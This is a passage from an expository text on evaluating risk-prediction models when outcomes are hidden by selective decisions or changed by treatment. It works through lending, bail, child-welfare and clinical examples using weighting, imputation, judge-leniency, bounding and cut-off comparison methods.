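An evaluator can test some of the assumptions with data from the old trial. For example, if two models disagreed about certain patients and one was right, those patients should have done at least as well on average when their doctors saw the correct prediction as when they saw the wrong one. If they did significantly worse, the first assumption is wrong. Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption, because an average can hide harm to some patients, and a future model may make different kinds of prediction.

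The assumptions are most plausible for a diagnosis that doctors can confirm later. An alert doesn't change whether a patient already has pneumonia, and doctors who learn of it sooner can usually treat it better. The assumptions are much less plausible for predictions that change their own outcomes, such as the septic shock alarm, because nobody knows the correct prediction for a treated patient.

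Correct predictions can also do harm, as they did at Hospital B. In Dane County, a correct warning that someone will miss court may lead to bail that costs the person money without making them attend.

The Colorado trial suggests that a low score can change a decision as much as a high one. When scores were hidden, teams investigated Black children with below-median scores far more often than other children with such scores, but the rates were similar when teams saw the scores. This result is uncertain because only 170 Black children took part. If the effect is real, an agency that treated low scores as neutral when evaluating its next model could miss it.

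## How can predictions be scored for people who were refused?

With selective labels, outcomes exist only for people whom somebody approved, released or tested. An evaluator who checks a model only on these people can misjudge how accurate it is for everyone.

Suppose a lender tries out a new model on old records of 1,000 applicants. A loan officer had interviewed them all and approved 700. The last row of the table contains figures that the lender could never see:

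| Model's score | Officer's decision | Applicants | Would default | Default rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Approved | 500 | 50 | 10% |
| 30% | Approved | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| 30% | Refused | 300 | 190 | 63% |

Among the 700 people with loans, the model is perfectly calibrated and its Brier score is 0.124. Among all 1,000 applicants, half of those scored at 30% would default, and the Brier score is 0.190. The model looks more accurate in the loan records than it is because the officer turned away the people it was most wrong about.

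The AUC in this example errs in the other direction. It is lower among approved applicants (0.65) than among all applicants (0.74) because the officer refused many people whom the model had correctly ranked as risky. An evaluator therefore can't just lower every measure by a safety margin. Liu and colleagues report that researchers have found that testing lending models on approved applicants systematically misrepresents both their accuracy and their fairness for all applicants.

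### Recorded and unrecorded reasons

Whether the lender can correct the error from its records depends on why the officer refused people. If the officer used only information in the database, approved and refused applicants with the same records have the same average risk:

P(Y = 1 | records, refused) = P(Y = 1 | records, approved).

Statisticians call such outcomes "missing at random", although the refusals weren't random. If the officer turned people away for giving evasive answers that nobody wrote down, the two sides are no longer equal, and in the example they are 63% and 30%.

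*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives some ordinary ways for this to happen. Staff may overrule a good score because a court has ordered the applicant to pay a debt, and the model has no data on court orders. An old scorecard may have used information that privacy rules now forbid. A lender can rarely tell from its data how much such reasons matter, because it would need the refused applicants' outcomes.

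If the records explain the refusals, the lender can use inverse-probability weighting, which gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble refused ones. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) also lists "doubly robust" methods, which combine these weights with a model of the missing outcomes and give the right answer if either the weights or the model is correct.

Both methods need overlap, and lenders and courts often lack it. If software refuses everyone above a certain score, the evaluator has no approved applicants in that range to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) gives the example of New Hampshire, where a defendant charged with murder may be ineligible for release before trial. The paper suggests treating experts as correct where they almost always agree. For example, if call workers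 at a child abuse hotline investigate a certain kind of report less than 5% of the time, the evaluator would record the children in those reports as not needing removal from home.

The researchers tried this on reports about 47,305 children in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. It made little difference to measured accuracy, because workers dismissed few reports with that much certainty. In a second, partly artificial dataset, where the confident dismissals were correct by design, a model trained only on investigated cases had a serious weakness that showed up only when the test included the dismissed cases. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, a later paper by De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), warns that experts may also agree because they share a bias, and that the data alone cannot rule this out.

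### A lender that approved loans at random

A lender can avoid these assumptions by approving some applicants regardless of their score, the credit version of a holdout group. Few lenders have done this and shared the results. Kozodoi and colleagues obtained data from Monedo, an online lender that made small loans in Spain between 2013 and 2019. The data included 2,409 pieces of information about each application, from stated income to the time taken to fill in the form. The researchers counted a loan as bad if the borrower fell behind for at least three months in a row.

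| | Accepted by score | Rejected by score | Approved at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 39,579 | 18,047 | 1,967 |
| Bad loans | 39% | Unknown | 66% |

The data can't include everyone Monedo rejected. Accepted applications outnumber rejected ones by more than two to one, and at that ratio the overall default rate would stay below 66% even if every rejected applicant had defaulted. Monedo actually accepted between 20% and 40% of applications. If the random sample represents the same applicants, between 73% and 84% of those Monedo refused would have defaulted.

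The team trained scorecards on accepted loans and estimated their accuracy in several ways without using the random sample's outcomes. They compared each estimate with the scorecard's actual accuracy on the random sample. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error of each method. The last column shows the error in estimating the share of bad loans if the lender approved the best-scoring 20% to 40% of applicants.

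| Method | Error in AUC | Error in Brier score | Error in share of bad loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore rejected applicants | 0.123 | 0.031 | 3.6 points |
| Reweight accepted applicants | 0.128 | 0.035 | 3.2 points |
| Doubly robust | Not available | 0.051 | 11.7 points |
| Bayesian method | 0.011 | 0.007 | 1.3 points |

An error of 0.123 is large when the true AUC was about 0.80. Reweighting did no better overall than ignoring the rejected applicants, because reweighting the accepted applicants can't represent kinds of people Monedo never accepted. The doubly robust method did even worse. It had to predict the missing results from thousands of variables, and it can't estimate an AUC, which depends on pairs of loans rather than on each loan separately.

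### Filling in the missing outcomes

The Bayesian method needs a prior, which here means a probability of default for each rejected applicant that the lender settles on before the test. Kozodoi and colleagues take it from the score that led to the rejection, or from rescoring the applicant with a model the lender used in the past. The method then works as follows:

1. For each rejected applicant, the computer draws a made-up outcome. Someone with a prior of 60% becomes a defaulter in 60% of draws.
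2. It adds these applicants to the accepted ones, whose outcomes are real, and calculates the AUC or any other measure for the whole group.
3. It repeats the draw at least 100 times and averages the results, stopping when another draw hardly changes the average.

In the loan officer example, a prior of 60% for the 300 refused applicants would give an average Brier score of 0.186, close to the true 0.190. A prior of 30% would give 0.150, which is too low but still closer than the 0.124 from approved loans alone, because the test now includes the right proportion of riskier applicants.

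This helps to explain why the method beat accepts-only testing in simulations even when the team badly corrupted the prior. But the method can't reveal that refused applicants are riskier than the lender believed. A lender that took its prior from the model under test would be assuming part of the answer. In the main simulation, the estimate from accepted loans was that 1.4% of future loans would go bad, but the true figure was 21%. The Bayesian method cut the typical error only by about half, from 20 percentage points to 9.

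The method did much better with Monedo's real data, perhaps because software made all of Monedo's lending decisions and unrecorded reasons played little part. Errors would probably be larger at a bank whose staff often overrule the score. The method also requires the lender to keep data on people it refused, which raises privacy concerns. The data must include accepted and refused applicants from the same period, in their true proportions.

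Lenders have long used similar guesses to train models, a practice called reject inference. At Monedo, labelling every refused applicant as a defaulter reduced the new model's AUC on the random sample from 0.798 to 0.668. The team's technique labels a refused applicant only if they are neither too different from accepted applicants nor too similar to them, and a simple model is confident about them. It raised the AUC to 0.817.

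Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that lenders have more to gain from better testing than from reject inference. Assuming a $375 loan and a 50% loss on each default, they estimate that reject inference adds $2.97 of profit per loan and that choosing the acceptance rate with the Bayesian method adds $29.27. The larger figure looks too high, because in the same analysis they estimate that the Bayesian method gains at most 5.67 cents per dollar lent, or about $21 on a $375 loan.

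*The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) is more sceptical about reject inference. It re-examines the records of a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and recorded 169 defaults. In 2013, a team used a statistical model of the bank's refusals to correct for the missing outcomes. The new paper, by a member of that team, reproduces the analysis and finds that the data do not identify what the model was meant to correct for. It also cites Scarone and Baeza-Yates, who found that when a lender retrains its model repeatedly, reject inference can raise accuracy while recall collapses.

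### Using lenient judges to test stricter rules

Courts can't easily release defendants at random, but many assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses this variation in a method called contraction.

Suppose two judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The lenient judge releases 900, of whom 180 miss court. The strict judge releases 700, of whom 120 miss court. To test whether a model would choose better than the strict judge, the evaluator starts with the 900 defendants the lenient judge released and imagines detaining the 200 with the highest predicted risk of missing court. If 90 of those 200 missed court, then 90 of the remaining 700 did too. Using the model would therefore result in 30 fewer defendants missing court than under the strict judge, with the same number detained.

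The evaluator doesn't have to guess what any detained person would have done, because the lenient judge released all 900. This makes the method useful even when judges act on things that nobody recorded. It has several limits, though:

- It can only test rules at least as strict as the most lenient judge. Nothing in these records shows what would happen if a court released 95% of defendants.
- The 100 people whom the lenient judge detained stay detained under every imagined rule, even if the model would have released some of them. The test is therefore of the model combined with the lenient judge's own caution.
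- Only the lenient judge's cases count, so the estimate may rest on a small part of the data.
- If the lenient judge works at a court with less serious cases, the comparison is unfair.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg and colleagues applied the idea to bail in New York City, where the law told judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date. They sorted judges into five groups by leniency. They then took the defendants released by the most lenient group and let a model choose whom else to detain until it matched each stricter group. The stricter judges had detained extra people from across the range of predicted risk, rather than just the next-riskiest, so the model could prevent as many missed court dates while jailing far fewer people.

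The study's best-known estimates are that a model could reduce missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by about 40% without more missed court dates. These estimates need a stronger assumption than contraction does, because the model would release some people whom judges had detained, and the researchers had to predict how those people would behave from released defendants with similar records.

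Another method is to extend the trend across judges to an imaginary judge who releases everyone. In the example, 17.1% of released defendants miss court under the judge who releases 70%, and 20% under the judge who releases 90%. A straight line through these points reaches about 21% at a release rate of 100%. This estimates the risk among all defendants only if the trend stays straight beyond the release rates of real judges, where there is no data to check it.

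*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls earlier uses of several decision-makers largely heuristic. It treats the assignment of judges as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects the decision but is unrelated to any hidden features of the case. The paper uses this to work out when the records determine a model's error rate exactly and when they only narrow it to a range. In the example of the two judges, the strict judge's cases alone imply that between 12% and 42% of all defendants would miss court if released, depending on how many of the 300 people in jail would have done so. The lenient judge's cases narrow this to between 18% and 28%. Because defendants were assigned to judges at random, the narrower range applies to both groups.

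### Reporting a range

When unrecorded reasons may matter and there are no lenient judges, an evaluator can work out the best and worst results that fit the records. Without further assumptions, the range between them is often too wide to use. At the German bank, the default rate among all applicants would have been 1.7% if none of the 5,780 refused applicants had defaulted, and 61% if all of them had. A larger sample would not narrow this range, because its width comes from the share of people refused rather than from chance.

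*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) narrows the range by assuming a limit on how much refused people can differ from approved people with the same records. In the loan officer's case, the evaluator might assume that the default rate of refused applicants scored at 30% is between 0 and 40 percentage points higher than that of approved applicants with the same score. If 30% of those approved applicants default, the rate for the refused applicants would be between 30% and 70%.

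| Assumption about the 300 refused applicants | Default rate among all 1,000 | Model's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| As risky as approved applicants with the same score | 20% | 0.150 |
| Up to 40 points riskier | 20% to 32% | 0.150 to 0.198 |
| None | 11% to 41% | 0.114 to 0.234 |
| True values | 30% | 0.190 |

The assumption reduces the width of the Brier range from 0.120 to 0.048. If the true difference were 50 points, however, the true Brier score would lie outside the narrower range, and the evaluator could not detect the error from the records.

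An evaluator needs a basis for the 40-point limit. Rambachan and colleagues suggest using a related outcome that the lender can see for everyone, such as default on other credit, or the random assignment of decision-makers. An evaluator with neither can calculate how much riskier refused applicants would have to be to change the lender's decision. Suppose the lender will adopt the model only if its Brier score is below 0.18. The model passes unless refused applicants are at least 25 points riskier than approved ones with the same score. Managers who know how officers make decisions can then judge whether a gap that large is believable.

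The researchers did this with personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored unrecorded reasons suggested a credit score was more accurate for people with higher incomes. The researchers calculated a "breakdown" level, the amount of unrecorded difference at which this gap would disappear. They also found that different assumptions changed which applicants a model rated as high-risk, so the choice of limit could affect who gets a loan as well as how accurate the model seems. Their approach also allows for applicants who turn down the bank's offer, since their repayment can't be observed either.

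An evaluator can sometimes tell which of two models is more accurate even when the range of possible error rates for each is wide. Suppose a lender refused 300 of 1,000 loan applicants, and two approval rules disagree about only 50 of those 300. Each rule's error rate could vary by 30 percentage points depending on the unknown outcomes. But the rules make the same mistakes wherever they agree, so the unknown outcomes can favor either rule by at most 50 errors. If one rule makes 60 fewer errors among the approved applicants, it makes fewer errors overall, whatever the refused applicants would have done.

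In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) extend this reasoning to all possible rules at once. A rule is on their "frontier" if no other rule can reduce errors for one of two groups of people, or make the outcome fairer, without making something else worse. They ask whether any way of filling in the missing outcomes would put an organisation's current rule on the frontier. If none would, they can construct a single alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This could matter in a discrimination case, where a court may ask whether an employer or lender had a less harmful option.

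The result holds when accuracy means the share of wrong decisions and fairness means similar approval rates for both groups. For other measures, the paper estimates the frontier only by assuming that recorded information explains who has an outcome. The October 2026 draft doesn't include tests on real data, so it isn't yet clear how often a real rule would fail the test.

### When the score sets the interest rate

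All these methods assume that an applicant has one potential outcome if approved. A lender that charges riskier people more breaks that assumption, because an applicant may repay at one interest rate and default at a higher one. Suppose 20% of a group would default at an interest rate of 10%, and 26% would default at an interest rate of 20%. A model predicts that 26% will default, so the lender charges 20% interest, and 26% default. The prediction looks perfect, but the higher interest rate caused some of the defaults.

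Approving applicants at random does not solve this. If the lender still sets interest rates from applicants' scores, the random loans also show 26%. The lender learns the risk under deployment for people it would normally refuse, but not how those people would behave on cheaper terms. To find that out, the lender also has to vary the terms at random, for example by charging half the group 10% interest and the other half 20%.

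People who accept a loan at a high interest rate may differ from those who accept one at a low rate. Borrowers with other options may turn down a 20% offer, leaving a riskier group behind. The lender can separate this effect from the burden of the payments by offering everyone 20% and then cutting the rate to 10% for a random half of those who accept. Both halves agreed to the same offer, so a difference in defaults comes from the rate they paid.

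*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) deals with both problems together, since some outcomes are hidden and the visible ones depend on the model in use. It assumes that similar applicants have similar risks, and that a small change to the model changes anyone's risk only slightly. The evaluator can then estimate a range for a refused applicant from an accepted one:

observed risk ± (Lₓ × difference between the applicants + L_θ × difference between the models).

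Lₓ is the most that risk could change per unit of difference between applicants, and L_θ is the most it could change per unit of difference between models. Suppose a similar applicant had a 20% risk under last year's model, the difference between the two people could change the risk by at most 10 percentage points, and the change of model could change it by at most 5. The refused applicant's risk is then between 5% and 35%. If there are several accepted applicants to compare, each gives a range, and the evaluator keeps only the part where all the ranges overlap. Someone has to supply Lₓ and L_θ, and a lender that has never varied its interest rates independently of its scores has little basis for choosing L_θ.

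### What random approval costs

Kozodoi and colleagues' profit formula makes it possible to estimate the price of Monedo's random sample. A loan of amount A at interest rate i, with probability of default p, loses a share L of the repayment if the borrower defaults. Its expected profit is

A × (1 + i) × (1 − p × L) − A.

For an assumed average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, with half of the repayment lost on default, the lender breaks even when 30% of borrowers default. At the random sample's default rate of 66%, it loses about $80 per loan, or $158,000 on all 1,967 loans. The loan size and interest rate come from American statistics, so Monedo's actual loss may have been quite different.

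That sample measures the default rate among all applicants to within about 2 percentage points. A sample of 500 would cost about $40,000 and measure it to within 4 points. If better testing adds $21 to the profit on each loan, a lender would recover the cost of the larger sample after about 7,500 ordinary loans, less than a fifth of the number Monedo accepted in these data. This comparison favors random approval, because $21 is the most the Bayesian method could add, and that method needs no random loans once a lender trusts its prior. But without the random sample, nobody could have known that the Bayesian estimates were accurate at Monedo and the reweighted ones were not.

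A lender can also choose which cases to spend money on observing, as Stripe does when it releases suspect payments. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which studies the risk of very large losses, ranks groups of cases by how much uncertainty each dollar spent observing their outcomes would remove. Observing a group isn't worth the money if its outcomes could not change the decision, even when little is known about that group.

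The formula doesn't count the loans' effects on borrowers. Some people the lender would have refused will repay and benefit from the loan, but at Monedo most would probably have fallen behind and been left with a debt and a worse credit record. With a $375 loan the harm is limited, and the lender can reduce it further by writing off the debts of people it approved only for the test. Such a test would be much harder to defend for mortgages, because a family that defaults can lose its home.

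## Can existing records replace an experiment?

Existing records can sometimes replace an experiment if doctors have treated similar patients differently and the records include the reasons for those decisions. An evaluator can then use the untreated patients to estimate how accurate a score would be if nobody got the treatment, and the treated patients to estimate how accurate it would be if everybody did. Both estimates measure how accurately the score predicts risk under a fixed treatment, which is the target that suits a score meant to guide treatment. This method does not withhold warnings from any patient, but it needs assumptions that randomization would make unnecessary.

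### Weighting the untreated patients

Hospital C has not yet shown the score to its doctors, who treat patients on their own judgement. The software estimates that 200 patients each have a 40% risk without treatment. Half of them have a mild form of the illness and half a severe form, and treatment halves the risk for both groups.

| | Mild | Severe | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 | 200 |
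| Risk without treatment | 20% | 60% | 40% |
| Treated patients | 50 | 80 | 130 |
| Events among treated patients | 5 | 24 | 29 |
| Untreated patients | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Events among untreated patients | 10 | 12 | 22 |

The score is correct, but the records seem to contradict it. The event rate across all 200 patients is 26% (51 patients) because many had the treatment. Among the 70 untreated patients it is 31% (22 patients) because the doctors treated most of the severe cases.

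Inverse-probability weighting corrects this. A mild patient had a 50% chance of going untreated, so each untreated mild patient counts twice. A severe patient had a 20% chance, so each untreated severe patient counts five times. The weighted event rate is

(10 × 2 + 12 × 5) / (50 × 2 + 20 × 5) = 80 / 200 = 40%.

The same method, applied to the treated patients with weights of 2 for mild cases and 1.25 for severe ones, gives a treated risk of 20%. An evaluator who compared the raw rates, 31% untreated and 22% treated, would think the treatment prevented 9 events per 100 patients instead of 20.

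The weighted 40% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, mainly because the estimate for severe patients comes from only 20 people. If all 200 had gone untreated, the margin would be 7 points.

### Three conditions

Boyer, Dahabreh and Steingrimsson (2025), in *Estimating and evaluating counterfactual prediction models*, prove that this kind of correction recovers a model's accuracy under three conditions:

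- The recorded data explain who was treated. Among patients with the same records, those who got the treatment and those who didn't would have had the same average outcome under either option.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of each treatment being compared. This is the overlap condition.
- The treatment is well defined, so that a patient recorded as treated has the outcome Y(1). This fails if "treated" covers very different doses, or if treating one patient changes another's outcome.

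The prediction model can be wrong, since the aim is to measure its errors. It can also omit variables that the correction uses. Hospital C's score omits severity, but the evaluator can use severity to calculate the weights. Once doctors start seeing the score, the evaluator has to include it in that calculation, because it then affects who gets treated.

If nobody at Hospital C had recorded severity, the first condition would fail. The evaluator would know only that 70 of the 200 patients went untreated, and would give each of them the same weight of 200/70, which would leave the event rate at 31%. The score would look too high, and lowering it to 31% would make it less accurate. Nothing in the data would reveal the mistake, so the evaluator would need a range like those for refused loan applicants.

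If the doctors had treated every severe patient, the second condition would fail. The untreated group would contain only mild patients, and no weighting could make them represent severe ones. The records would still support an estimate of 20% for the untreated risk of mild patients, but the untreated risk of all 200 patients could be anywhere from 10% to 60%.

Too little overlap is almost as bad as none. If the doctors had left only two severe patients untreated, each would have a weight of 50. The estimate would be 10%, 35% or 60%, depending on whether neither, one or both of them had the event.

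### Formulas for the Brier score, calibration and AUC

Let a be the treatment option of interest, 1 for treatment and 0 for none. Let eᵢ be the probability, given the records, that patient i received option a. The evaluator usually estimates it with a statistical model of the doctors' decisions. The weight wᵢ is 1/eᵢ for patients who received option a and 0 for everyone else. Boyer and colleagues' formula for the Brier score is then

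Brier score under a = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ × (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

For calibration, the evaluator compares a predicted probability p with the weighted event rate among the patients who received that prediction:

event rate under a = Σ wᵢyᵢ / Σ wᵢ.

Few patients share exactly the same prediction in practice, so evaluators group similar predictions or draw a smooth curve through them. For the AUC, each pair again counts in proportion to the product of its two weights:

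AUC under a = Σ wᵢwⱼcᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢwⱼ,

where patient i had the event, patient j did not, and cᵢⱼ is 1 if i has the higher score, ½ if the scores tie and 0 otherwise.

Among the untreated of Hospital C's 200 patients, weighting raises the Brier score from 0.223 to 0.240, the true value. To calculate an AUC, we add 800 untreated patients with a score of 5%, of whom 40 have the event. Weighting then raises the AUC from 0.65 to 0.77, the same as in the original 1,000-patient cohort.

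Boyer and colleagues also extend the method to mixtures of treatment. Suppose another hospital treats a random half of both mild and severe patients. To estimate the score's accuracy there, the evaluator weights each patient by the probability of the treatment they received under the new policy, divided by its probability under the old one. An untreated severe patient gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and a treated one gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted event rate among the 200 is 30%, halfway between the untreated and treated risks, as expected when half the patients are treated.

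### Doubly robust estimates

An evaluator can also model the outcomes instead of the doctors' decisions. At Hospital C, this means estimating the risk among untreated patients separately for mild and severe cases, then averaging those estimates over all 200 patients, which again gives 40%. This tends to be more precise than weighting, but it fails if the outcome model is wrong, just as weighting fails if the treatment model is wrong.

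The doubly robust methods mentioned earlier need only one of these two models to be right. Let mᵢ be the quantity to average, such as the squared error, and let hᵢ be the outcome model's prediction of it for a patient with the same records under option a. The estimate is

(1/n) × Σ [hᵢ + wᵢ × (mᵢ − hᵢ)].

The second term uses the outcome model's weighted errors to correct its average prediction. In an estimate of untreated risk, mᵢ is the outcome. Suppose the outcome model wrongly predicts 30% for everyone. It then predicts 15 events among the 50 untreated mild patients, who actually had 10, and 6 among the 20 untreated severe patients, who had 12. The weighted errors add up to 2 × (−5) + 5 × 6 = 20 events, or 10 percentage points across 200 patients. Adding this to 30% gives the correct 40%.

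| Outcome model | Treatment model | Estimated untreated risk |
|---|---|---|
| Right: 20% mild, 60% severe | Wrong: everyone has a 35% chance of going untreated | 40% |
| Wrong: 30% for everyone | Right: 50% mild, 20% severe | 40% |
| Wrong: 30% for everyone | Wrong: everyone has a 35% chance of going untreated | 31% |

The last row also shows roughly what happens when nobody records severity, because neither model can then be right. Double robustness protects against choosing the wrong formula for the available data, but not against missing data or missing overlap.

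### Treatment that starts later

Many patients start treatment months or years after a prediction. Studying only those who never started gives a biased estimate of patients' untreated risk, even when treatment decisions are random.

Suppose 100 patients begin untreated and 20 die in the first year. Doctors then start treating a random 40 of the 80 survivors. Of the 40 who remain untreated, 8 die in the second year. At that rate, 16 of the 80 would have died that year if no one had been treated, so the two-year untreated risk is 36%. But 28 of the 60 patients who were never treated died, or 47%, because that group includes all 20 who died before they could start treatment and only 40 of the 80 who survived the first year.

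Keogh and van Geloven (2023), in *Prediction under interventions*, avoid this bias in two steps. They follow each patient only until the patient departs from the treatment plan being evaluated, such as "never start". They then weight the patients who remain by

w(t) = 1 / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₜ),

where qₖ is the probability that a patient with the same history keeps to the plan at visit k. In the example, the first 20 deaths have a weight of 1 and the next 8 have a weight of 2, because half the survivors stayed untreated. The weighted total is 36 deaths per 100 patients, which is correct.

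The earlier formulas need only a small change. A patient who has the event gets their weight at that moment, and a patient who reaches the end of the period without it gets their final weight. Patients who depart from the plan before either point get a weight of zero. If other patients moved away or the study ended before their outcome was known, a second weight accounts for them.

The history must include measurements taken after the original prediction. A doctor may start statins because a patient's cholesterol has risen since the first visit, so the first reading alone doesn't explain the decision. Overlap also shrinks over long periods. If patients have an 80% chance of staying untreated at each of ten visits, only 11% remain untreated after all ten, so each of them has a weight of about 9.

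### How well the estimates work

In simulations, the evaluator knows the true accuracy and can check the estimates against it. Boyer and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations of a model's accuracy in an untreated population. The averages were:

| Method | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.211 | 0.784 |
| Using all outcomes and ignoring treatment | 0.207 | 0.742 |
| Weighting with the right treatment model | 0.212 | 0.782 |
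| Weighting with a wrong treatment model | 0.221 | 0.762 |
| Doubly robust with a wrong treatment model | 0.212 | 0.782 |

Weighting with the wrong model improved the estimate of the AUC but made the estimate of the Brier score less accurate than it was with no correction. Even with the right model, weighted estimates varied more across simulations than those from the outcome model.

In a separate simulation, ignoring treatment led to the wrong choice of model. A model designed to predict untreated outcomes had an average squared error of 1.0 in an untreated population, compared with 3.6 for an ordinary model. But on the recorded outcomes, which included those of treated patients, its error was 5.5, compared with 2.9 for the ordinary model.

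Keogh and van Geloven simulated 1,000 datasets of 3,000 patients, about half of whom started treatment at some point. In one scenario, the model predicted too many events, and the true ratio of observed to predicted events without treatment was 0.86. The weighted estimate was also 0.86. Using only never-treated patients gave 0.97, so a badly calibrated model would have looked almost right. They then deliberately violated the method's assumptions, for example by leaving the cause of treatment out of the weights, and tested two plans, never treating and always treating. The weighted estimates became biased, but in 81% to 90% of comparisons they were still closer to the truth than estimates from only the patients who had followed the plan.

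Real data are harder to judge because nobody knows the true answer. Boyer and colleagues used a study of American adults to ask how well two models would predict ten-year heart attacks and strokes if nobody took statins. They had 4,149 eligible people and 288 events. One model was an ordinary one, and the other was designed for people not taking statins. The Brier scores, with standard errors in brackets, were:

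| Method | Ordinary model | Statin-free model |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring statins | 0.069 (0.003) | 0.072 (0.003) |
| Outcome model | 0.086 (0.005) | 0.085 (0.004) |
| Weighting | 0.109 (0.013) | 0.099 (0.009) |
| Doubly robust | 0.090 (0.006) | 0.087 (0.005) |

All three corrections suggest that both models would be less accurate without statins, and that the statin-free model would then be slightly better. The statin-free model was also better calibrated, while the ordinary model generally underestimated untreated risk. But the three corrections should agree if their supporting models are right, and they differ, so Boyer and colleagues conclude that at least one of those supporting models may be wrong. An evaluator who had tried only one correction would not have seen this disagreement.

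Keogh and van Geloven applied their method to 43,190 people on the US liver transplant waiting list. Their models predicted each person's three-year risk of dying or becoming too ill to stay on the list, with a transplant now and with no transplant. The average predicted risk was 12% with a transplant and 54% without one, and both averages were close to the weighted event rates. The models ranked patients by risk fairly well without a transplant (AUC 0.78), but only slightly better than chance with one (AUC 0.55).

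Two details make these results less certain. The researchers split their data by observation rather than by person, so some people appeared in both the training and the test data, which can make a model look more accurate than it is. They also report a 67% lower Brier score for the no-transplant model than for predicting the average risk for everyone. A calibrated model with that reduction would have an AUC of at least 0.83, so the reduction is inconsistent with the reported AUC. Very large weights may explain the discrepancy.

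### Comparing cases on either side of a cut-off

Weighting can't help if a hospital, like a lender with a strict cut-off, treats everyone above a certain score and nobody below it. But such a cut-off makes another comparison possible. If the hospital treats patients with a predicted risk of 30% or more, those at 29% and 31% should be almost equally ill, yet only the second group gets treatment. The difference between their outcomes estimates the effect of treatment at the cut-off:

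effect = event rate just above − event rate just below.

This is a regression discontinuity design. It requires a patient's risk, both with and without treatment, to change smoothly with the score around the cut-off. It fails if doctors can adjust a patient's score to move it over the cut-off, or if something else also changes there, such as eligibility for a different service.

The design provides only a little information about accuracy. Outcomes among patients just below the cut-off show whether a predicted risk of 29% is right without treatment, but not whether patients with a predicted risk of 60% would have had that risk if untreated.

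Wisconsin's public schools are a large example. Since 2012, the state's Dropout Early Warning System has estimated the chance that each student in grades 5 to 8 will finish high school on time. The system uses cut-offs to sort students into risk categories, and the state recommends that schools consider high-risk students first. Perdomo and colleagues used data on more than 200,000 students from 2013 to 2021 to compare those on either side of the cut-offs. They estimated that being placed in a higher-risk category raised on-time graduation by 5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −2 to 12.

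The result is compatible with a substantial benefit, no effect or a small harm. The interval is wide despite the large number of students because those far from a cut-off contribute little to the estimate. The estimate is also of the effect of the label, not of any particular kind of help. Only about two-thirds of schools regularly logged on to the system, but an analysis of only active users was also inconclusive.

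The system did rank students well. About 97% of low-risk students graduated on time, compared with 70% of high-risk students. These outcomes were recorded while the system was in use, so the labels could have widened or narrowed the gap. If the 5-point gain applied to every high-risk student, 65% of them would have graduated on time without the label, and the gap would have been slightly larger. The labels therefore probably did not create the system's apparent accuracy.

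Perdomo and colleagues doubt that individual scores are needed. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts, and within the same school, students' test scores and other recorded characteristics were only weakly related to graduation. They argue that a model using only facts about schools and districts could choose students for help just as effectively. Their argument assumes that help works equally well for any student who isn't already very likely to graduate. If that is right, making individual scores more accurate might not change the number of graduates.

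### When the model or cut-off changes

The usual cut-off comparison assumes that the model and the cut-off stay fixed. Hospitals often update both, and patients who scored 15% on last year's model may differ from those who score 15% today. Earlier patients' outcomes can also affect how later patients are treated. If a treatment prevents several events and the hospital retrains its model on the results, the new model may score the next patient below the cut-off, and that patient would then go untreated.

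Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025), in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, propose calculating the score each patient would have received at every other point in the study. These "counterfactual risks" form a profile of how each version of the model, with its cut-off, would have rated the patient. The method has three steps:

1. Fit a model of the outcome, using each patient's score profile and whether they were above the cut-off when they arrived. Successive versions usually give similar scores, so a few summary numbers can replace the full profile.
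2. Predict each patient's outcome with and without treatment.
3. Average the difference between these predictions, giving most weight to patients whose score under the latest version is close to the cut-off.

Changing the treatment cut-off can even make the records more useful. If the cut-off rises from 10% to 15%, a patient with a 12% risk is treated before the change, but a similar patient who arrives afterwards is not. The records then contain treated and untreated patients with the same profile, which would never happen with a fixed cut-off.

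The team tested the method on simulated heart-disease programmes, each with 3,000 patients based on a US health survey. These are the results of one run of each:

| What changes | Outcome | Estimated effect (95% interval) | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-off, to refer 30% of patients | Attending a preventive visit | 24.0 points (19.3 to 28.8) | 24.7 points |
| Cut-off, to refer 30% of patients | Cholesterol, mg/dL | −2.0 (−3.1 to −1.0) | −1.7 |
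| Cut-off, to treat three patients for each one who benefits | Cholesterol, mg/dL | −3.0 (−3.9 to −2.0) | −2.7 |
| Model, by recalibration | Cardiovascular events | 13.2 points (3.9 to 22.5) | 9.0 points |
| Model, by removing race and gender | Cardiovascular events | 12.8 points (3.4 to 22.1) | 9.0 points |

Every interval included the true effect, but the estimates were over 40% too high in the two runs where the model changed. Across 2,000 repetitions of each scenario, the method still had less bias and smaller errors than four alternatives, including ordinary weighting and a doubly robust estimate.

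Its most questionable assumption is that patients arriving at different times come from the same population and respond to treatment in the same way. Hospitals often update a model because their patients or treatments have changed. The method also requires that no single patient has much influence on an update. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues therefore recommend waiting before the first update, making changes gradually and not updating too often. They estimate the effect of being above the cut-off, whether or not patients take the treatment.

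### What happened between the score and the treatment?

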